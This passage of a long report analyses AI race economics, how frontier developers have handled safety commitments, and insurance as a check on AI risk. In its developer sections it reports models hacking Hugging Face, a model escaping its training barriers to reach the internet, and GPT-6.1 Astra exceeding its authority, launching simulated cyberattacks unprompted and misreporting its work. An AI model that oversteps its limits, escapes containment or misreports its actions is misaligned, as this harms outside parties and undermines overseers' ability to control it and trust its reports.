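|---|---|---|
| The contest and ignored harm | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest alone | About 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored harm alone | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, because of a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest from the full race cuts the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, about 91% of the gap. But if the companies take into account all the danger they create, removing the contest cuts it by only 27 points, or 39%. The contest and the ignored harm make each other worse, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger is more willing to take risks for the prize. So nobody can say exactly how much of the danger the contest causes. Gan averages the two percentages to get 65%.

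Gan took the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions rather than real-world estimates or predictions of the model. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to match. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. Gan cannot get the model to fit if the dangerous period would last less than about 13 months at full speed.

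The 69-month figure is also extreme, because to take that long the companies would have to cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power, which is close to stopping. If the common rule could delay them by only 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

The directions of the effects are more useful than the exact numbers. With two companies instead of three, the period lasts about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, it lasts about 15 months and the chance is 81%. If only one of the three adopts the very slow pace of the common rule, the other two slow down somewhat, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three.

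If every company raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond to the lower danger by racing faster.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace the common rule sets if each published all its capability discoveries immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each company would bear all the danger its own research added. But real companies would publish late or withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals could use what they published. The model also leaves out criminals who might use the discoveries.

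### Where the models agree and differ

All four of the 2026 models assume that companies care only about their own gains and losses. The models show how such companies would respond to incentives, but they aren't evidence of what real developers have done.

| Model | What companies choose | What makes them take risks | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | The prize for being first, especially with many rivals | Fewer competitors, or commitments that rivals believe |
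| Choi and colleagues | Whether to release now or test first | First-mover advantage and similar technologies | Very high risk, or the chance to learn from a rival |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to go at every moment | Profits that grow with capability | A high hazard and visible progress |
| Gan | One fixed share of computing power for research | The contest for the prize and ignored harm | A common rule |

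In all four, the gains from getting ahead can lead companies to take more risk than they would if they decided together. This is a stronger criticism of markets than the familiar one about harm to outsiders, because the risks could be bad even for the competing companies themselves.

The models disagree most about whether voluntary restraint can last, largely because they make different assumptions about whether companies can respond to each other. In Gan's model, each company picks one level of research and keeps to it, so nobody can punish a rival for breaking a pledge to slow down, and such pledges don't last. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond at any time, so the threat of a race can hold them to a slower pace. This difference also changes the effect of information. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team can use it to work out how much safety it must give up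 to win, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a company can use it to catch a rival that cheats. Real developers can respond to each other, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, but unlike the companies in that model, they number more than two and can't see everything their rivals do.

The models also differ on whether one careful company makes the others more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. Gan finds that their response depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. A company that hopes to lead by example therefore needs to know how much its rivals have to gain.

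The case for slowing down in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose again that racing makes profits grow by 6% a year. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of the companies' top speed instead of 50%, pacing would be more profitable than racing starting at a hazard of 0.012 instead of 0.03, because companies would give up less growth by waiting for it. In Gan's model, if safety research achieved nothing, even a common rule would not slow the companies down, because delay would only expose them to the same danger for longer.

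## What have AI developers done when safety cost them speed or sales?

A company that cared only about profit would slow down for safety only when doing so was profitable. Frontier developers have sometimes done more for safety than such a company would, but they have also dropped safety promises before those promises slowed them down or reduced their sales.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 may have been the most expensive case. The company trained the first version that spring but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude reached the public the following March. ChatGPT is still far more popular, though nobody knows how much of that gap the delay caused. Anthropic was a small research company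 at the time and might have struggled to serve millions of users.

### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

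Anthropic had already loosened some of the details by then. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these revisions among others:

- In October 2024 the company doubled the usual time between full rounds of testing from three months to six.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger one level in advance.
- In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

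Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It said, for example, that the three-month timetable had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. But it narrowed the security standard in the same month that the standard first took effect, which shows that a company can relax its own rules just when they begin to constrain it.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. It now separates the measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry. Of the latter, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but says this situation has not yet arisen.

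In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that it often can't tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. It also blamed slow government action and noted that, according to RAND, the strongest standard of protection against theft by foreign governments is "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

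Some promises remain, but most depend on what rivals do. The first two promises in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model and no rival will soon match it | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
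| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival with weak safeguards is level or ahead | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

A promise to pause would matter most in the last situation, because that is when competition pushes hardest against caution.

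Many people had thought the old policy was binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A reader replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly said the policy was binding more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but prefers that it did so openly rather than silently. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and the public has learned more from METR's sharp reviews of those reports than from the old promise.

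OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similarly said that their safeguards may depend on what other developers do. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks, to say "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may use this exception only if overall risk does not increase. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception and to another change that made tests for spreading disinformation optional. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

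These conditions are reasonable for a company that is willing to be careful if its rivals are. But they mean that one careless developer could give the other two grounds to relax their own precautions. And since developers can't see much of what their rivals do, each may assume the others are less careful than they really are.

### Models that developers delayed or withheld

OpenAI's own rules slowed it down in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that its Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company had also just learned that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

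OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. It estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said researchers could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took.

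The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. But the work may have made the model safer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. An earlier model, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

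OpenAI insists that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But any company whose software had just attacked someone else's network would have strong commercial reasons to secure its own. Another break-in before its planned share sale could have hurt OpenAI far more than losing two weeks of training.

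On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and a new model would have been the obvious centrepiece. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and telling users accurately what it had done. According to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model launched simulated cyberattacks unprompted more often than earlier models did.

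This was a real sacrifice, but paying customers would have noticed the faults. A business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. The case supports Zuckerberg's claim that developers have a commercial reason to make models behave, but it offers less evidence about dangers that customers never see.

OpenAI stopped work again that autumn after a model in training used a configuration mistake on September 20 to get past its barriers and gain limited access to the internet. The company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). It has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the new requirements slow the company's releases.

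Developers have also given up sales by restricting who can use their strongest hacking tools. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI and Google likewise reserve their most capable versions for vetted users. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of security customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as highly severe.

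Developers lose some sales by restricting access, but perhaps not many. Security professionals may pay well for a tool that criminals can't get, and restricted access makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by studying its answers. The checks on ordinary versions have a clearer downside, since OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking.

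In September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Decoder also noted reports from early 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

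The most recent case involves cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after their models found weaknesses. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing such research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside a few companies or one country, which is a good argument but also the usual one for racing.

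### A customer that punished limits

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract to OpenAI after a dispute over limits on military use. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that officials can use to keep a company's products out of government contracts.

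In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation, which rests on a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

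The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This could discourage safety measures well beyond those for weapons and surveillance. A developer needs some continuing control over a model to correct a dangerous fault or stop a customer from misusing it, and the government, a very large buyer, objected to that control.

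Consumers responded more favorably, and Claude rose to the top of the app store. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can win customers by sticking to its principles. The lost contract, worth up to $200 million, was also small for a company whose leaked prospectus, Basu reports, describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But contractors that depend on government work may now avoid Claude, so the designation could cost Anthropic much more than the contract. The refusal was probably not a calculated way to make money, because Anthropic could not have known that so many consumers would take its side.

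### Asking for a slowdown while racing

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed new restrictions.

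All four leaders who supported a slowdown were still building more powerful models. A developer can sincerely want a law that slows everyone down and still refuse to slow down without one, because if it slows down alone, it loses customers to rivals that are still creating most of the danger. Semafor reported earlier in the year that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

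OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a couple of weeks without falling out of the race, though not for a year.

Developers also have self-interested reasons to ask for rules. A shared limit on the speed of development would protect whoever was ahead when it took effect, and a large company can afford paperwork that a small one can't. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. If the government is likely to refuse, a developer also risks little by asking.

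The employees who signed the July letter are harder to dismiss, since many own shares that a slowdown might make less valuable. A public request from a company is weak evidence either way. Its support for a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals, such as a limit that applied only to the most capable model on the market, would be stronger evidence.

### The White House accord

The government did not impose a slowdown. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The accord asks each company for four layers of control and audit, which Infosecurity Magazine sets out:

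1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. It is also not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

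Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model of the race, the accord therefore does not slow anyone down, because each company gains as much from going faster as it did before. The audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to put more effort into safety at the same speed.

Companies have carried out some of the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside evaluators access, though their leaders had promised this before the signing. On December 3, US officials and the six companies met to set dates for the rest, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have its board committee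 meet to review compliance.

A board committee is not due to check whether its company is keeping the accord until four months have passed, and even that is only an aim. A group of senior officials is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

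### Judging motives from outside

Outsiders know only about the decisions that developers announce or somebody leaks. Developers have good reason to publicise a pause and keep quiet about a rushed test, while journalists and unhappy employees tend to look for rushed tests. Counting the known cases therefore can't show whether developers put safety first more often than not. The count would omit any model that a company quietly abandoned as too dangerous, and any model that it released despite a fault it kept secret.

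According to Basu, Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was also facing several investigations, which would have made it a poor time to sell, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead. Safety and business reasons may both have motivated the delay, and Altman himself might not know which mattered more.

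A company that cared only about profit would probably also have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and would certainly have tightened security after the Hugging Face break-in. It would have been less likely to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and less likely still to keep Claude off the market in 2022. These last two cases are fairly good evidence that something besides profit affects what Anthropic does, but poor evidence about what it will do next, because the company has since grown enormously and taken on investors who expect a return.

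The known pauses were also short. OpenAI's lasted 11 days and two weeks, and its largest training run was delayed somewhat longer. By contrast, the common rule in Gan's model would slow the race by years. No frontier developer has publicly faced a danger that would take even a year to fix while a less careful rival was just as far along. Anthropic's original policy specified what the company would do in that position, but its current policy does not.

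## Can insurance put a price on catastrophic AI risk?

A developer can relax its own safety rules when they cost it money, but an insurer that has agreed to pay for the developer's accidents has a reason to object. Some founders therefore hope insurance will make AI companies more careful without waiting for new laws. That hope is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, which insurers already cover in modest amounts. But nobody sells enough cover for a catastrophe, and insurers could do little about one without help from the law.

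### How a discount can pay for a precaution

An insurer estimates how often accidents will happen and how much they will cost, then charges somewhat more than the expected loss. It can charge less to customers who take precautions and refuse to insure those who won't. After an accident, it can investigate what went wrong and may refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms.

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the customer pay the first part of any loss.

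Suppose a small company runs an AI agent that has a 2% chance each year of doing $20 million of damage to other people. The company is worth $5 million, so it can't lose more than that. Better monitoring would cost $150,000 a year and halve the chance of an accident. An insurer offers to cover the whole $20 million for a premium 25% above its expected payout.

| | Yearly cost of accidents or insurance without monitoring | The same with monitoring | Saving | Does the company buy monitoring? |
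|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Insurance at one price for everyone | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | No |
| Insurance with a discount for monitoring | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Yes |

Monitoring reduces expected harm by $200,000, so it is worth its price. The discount gets the company to buy monitoring. If the premium were the same with or without monitoring, the company would have even less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance.

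But the company would buy this insurance only if its customers or the law required it. Even with the discount, it would spend $400,000 a year on insurance and monitoring to avoid an expected loss of $100,000.

### The AI Underwriting Company's plan

Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to make customers require it. Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic, and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. In their essay *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), the founders propose that insurance, standards and audits should reinforce each other:

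1. A standard lists the safeguards that an AI agent needs.
2. An auditor tests whether the agent has them.
3. An insurer uses the results to set a price, or to refuse cover.
4. Claims show which safeguards failed, and the standard improves.

If businesses prefer insured agents, the companies that sell agents will adopt the standard to get insurance. The insurer has a reason to keep the standard strict, because it loses money on every bad agent that passes. An ordinary auditor paid by the developer has much less to lose.

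AIUC wrote such a standard, AIUC-1, after consulting about 250 security and risk managers. TecnoAndroid describes about 5,000 tests, which include attempts to make the agent break its rules, invent facts or leak data. AI systems run the tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check. The company started with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*) and has since raised another $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

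The founders also want private insurers to cover at least the first $10 billion of damage from a catastrophe before any government money is available, so that insurers have a reason to study the danger. They accept that nobody can insure against extinction, but they think audits that prevent smaller catastrophes would also prevent some of the largest ones.

### What AI insurance covers so far

The first company to use insurance based on AIUC-1 was ElevenLabs, whose software lets businesses run AI agents that talk to customers. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false. Insurers other than AIUC provide the cover, so they have the strongest reason to care whether the certificate is reliable, and AIUC would suffer if they stopped trusting it.

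AIUC's competitors sell similar protection in fairly small amounts. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million per organisation. Testudo, which covers legal claims over what generative AI produces, offers up to $9.25 million (FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*).

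These policies have gaps. Armilla's first policy would pay for a chatbot's mistake only if the chatbot performed well below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain a large language model, so a strict reading of that exclusion could leave very little insured.

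Frontier developers need far more cover than a business with a chatbot. In October 2025 the Financial Times found that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A year later, insurers told The Wall Street Journal that the largest developers might face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. In the same story, carried by the Hindustan Times, Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said the developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

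When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it also warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every conceivable danger in such filings, but insurers agree with this warning.

### How established insurers have responded

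Most insurance against AI accidents is unintentional. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover are "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. An insurer can't offer a discount for reducing a risk it doesn't know it is covering.

Many insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. In 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to do so. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The coverage gap*. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that one removes cover for harms such as defamation, and a broader one also removes cover for injuries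 and property damage. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

Some insurers have taken a middle course between excluding AI losses and covering them in full. QBE and Beazley have put lower limits on certain AI losses within their cyber policies, according to Assured (2026), a broker that thinks press coverage of the change has been too gloomy. CFC has added explicit AI cover to some policies, Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to leave insurers that impose them.

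Exclusions might improve safety if they made businesses pay for their own AI accidents or look for an insurer that checks their precautions. But if a small company loses its cover and keeps using AI as before, its victims may go uncompensated, and no insurer will be checking its precautions.

David Sacks has suggested that insurance could help enforce the White House accord. Directors usually have insurance that covers them personally if someone sues them over their decisions. Sacks pointed out that the insurer could sometimes refuse to pay if the company's own staff had reported a safety problem. That would push directors to fix reported problems, but it might also make them prefer not to receive reports.

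### Why catastrophe is harder to insure

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so an insurer must rely on tests, simulations and expert opinion. If experts put the yearly chance of a disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the expected yearly payout on $1 billion of cover is between $1 million and $10 million. The insurer would probably charge for the worse case, and it would have no past losses from which to calculate a discount for safeguards. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* favours insurance but acknowledges that good models of the risks from frontier AI are still missing.

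Losses that happen together are a separate problem. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses $1 million of cover each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim every year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer will pay close to $100 million every year and needs only a little more than that in reserve. But if every business uses the same AI model, and a fault in it would hit them all, the insurer will probably pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion at once.

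The average payout is the same, but the insurer now needs to have $10 billion available. If investors want an extra $500 million a year for putting that much money at risk, each business must pay about $60,000 a year for cover with an expected payout of $10,000, and many would go without. Kevin Kalinich of Aon says insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

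AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI agents are becoming harder to insure because their capabilities are improving faster than their reliability and a few companies supply most of the models. The report describes a scenario with $100 billion in direct losses. It still forecasts that insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Rosanes mentions critics who point out that AIUC profits from demand for specialist AI insurance.

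The largest disasters would exceed any insurer's capital, and after extinction nobody would be left to receive a payment. Cristian Trout, a researcher at AIUC, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout also estimates that all American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, which would pay for only about a tenth of a $10 trillion disaster.

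Existing policies mostly don't cover these dangers. Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

### When insurers reduce harm

Trout asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. They can do so only if something already makes companies too careless and the insurers have the means and a reason to correct it. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), a shorter article by Trout, says the research was complete before Trout joined AIUC and that AIUC did not fund it.

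Trout expects insurers to add the least value where an accident hurts a company's own customers, because those customers already punish it by leaving. Much of the AI insurance now sold covers accidents of this kind, such as chatbots giving wrong answers. Insurance can still help buyers recognise a safer product, since an insurer with money at stake has some reason to check the product's safety.

Insurers have more neglect to correct when accidents are rare, large and harm outsiders. Trout thinks frontier developers neglect such accidents partly because they are racing for customers, their safety research also benefits rivals, and young companies tend to have overconfident founders. Insurers can be expected to take a longer view. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer that covers several rivals also doesn't care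 which of them wins, so it can fund research that helps them all. American car insurers jointly fund crash tests and research into safer cars for this reason.

An insurance premium alone would not slow a race. If a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages and an insurer charges it $100 million instead, the developer has just as much reason to hurry. Trout therefore expects insurers to set a minimum level of safety through inspections and conditions, but not necessarily to get companies to spend the right amount on safety.

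The $20 billion limit makes even that difficult for the worst dangers. Take the earlier example of a $20 billion precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. An insurer that covered the first $20 billion of damage would reduce its expected payout from $200 million to $100 million. It could offer a discount of about $100 million, far too little to persuade a developer to spend $20 billion. The insurer would also have no financial reason to make the precaution a condition of cover, because it is nearly as judgment-proof as the company it insures.

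But it might well insist on a $50 million precaution, such as isolating dangerous tests properly. Trout argues that insurable and uninsurable catastrophes share some causes, so preventing insurable ones should help prevent the others. That seems right for a model that escapes during a careless test, but insurance, like Weil's punitive damages, would do little about a disaster that comes without warning.

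### The case for compulsory cover

Trout doesn't expect developers to buy enough catastrophe insurance voluntarily, since people and companies tend to neglect rare disasters. Lewin-Smith's account suggests that the bigger obstacle is now a lack of sellers. A law requiring developers to buy insurance that nobody sold would amount to a ban.

Trout proposes that the law encourage a single specialised insurer that covers a few large developers, only for catastrophes. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If five developers each put in $4 billion, they could create $20 billion of cover without waiting for anyone to sell it. Each would lose money if another had an accident, so each would want the others inspected. A single insurer would also keep the benefit of its own research, and no competitor could undercut it by vetting developers less carefully.

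The law would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned and that covered no one else. Such an insurer could pay victims, but it would be unlikely to refuse cover to its only customer. OpenAI's idea of setting aside investors' money has the same weakness, because no outsider would check the company's precautions.

Evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests that compulsory cover can work. Trout cites the economist Judson Boomhower, who studied a rule that made it harder for Texan producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small companies' environmental record improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records. But the accidents in that industry were fairly common and familiar, and the required cover was large compared with the harm.

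AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favors compulsory insurance over private certifiers whom developers choose and pay. But developers would own Trout's mutual insurer, which might be as lenient as those certifiers if every developer wanted to move faster. They could agree to go easy on each other in inspections and leave outsiders with the risk of losses above $20 billion.

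Trout has suggested that the government act as the insurer of last resort for that remaining risk and charge developers according to the danger they create. A developer that created a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster would pay $10 billion a year. This would in effect be a tax, and the government could spend the money on safety without waiting for the disaster. But governments have found it hard to set the right price even for flood insurance, though they know a great deal about floods.

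CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, a promise to pay the losses that private insurers can't. The United States created one for terrorism after the September 11, 2001 attacks, which cost insurers more than $40 billion and led them to restrict coverage. Trout credits the scheme with bringing private insurers back, but also reports evidence that it made them less careful than insurers in comparable countries, because the scheme charges insurers nothing until after an attack.

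### Fire insurance

Fire insurance is the best precedent for AIUC's plan. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin helped found a mutual insurer in Philadelphia that inspected houses before insuring them and charged more for dangerous ones. In the 1830s Zachariah Allen made his Rhode Island textile mill much harder to burn and asked his insurer for a discount. When the insurer refused, Allen and other mill owners founded their own mutual, which inspected members' mills and rewarded precautions. Later such mutuals promoted automatic sprinklers.

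These insurers reduced losses as well as spreading them, without compulsory cover or government money. They had plenty of fires to learn from, and mill owners already wanted to protect their mills. Insurers did much worse with fires that spread across whole cities. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of them, and many customers never received full payment. A mill owner's precautions could not make the neighbours' wooden houses safe, so cities needed building codes. After a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in 1904, an association of insurers wrote a model code, but only governments could make builders follow it.

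### Nuclear insurance

Trout's mutual looks more like nuclear insurance. In the 1950s American insurers pooled their money but could offer reactor owners only $60 million of cover, far less than a serious accident might cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to buy insurance, added $500 million of government cover, and limited the industry's total liability to $560 million. The government's charge did not depend on how safe a plant was, so its cover gave owners no reason to make their plants safer.

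Congress later shifted most of the government's share to the reactor owners, who must help pay for one another's accidents. Each plant now has $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion.

Nuclear insurers have probably reduced losses a little. They inspect plants, and the mutual that insures the owners' property charges less for plants that score well in inspections by the institute the industry founded after Three Mile Island. But a federal regulator also inspects every reactor and can shut it down, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement in safety is due to insurance. The Three Mile Island accident cost liability insurers only about $71 million. A disaster on the scale of Fukushima, where the Japanese government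 has estimated costs of well over $100 billion, would use up the $16 billion available and leave victims dependent on Congress for the rest.

### Cyber insurance

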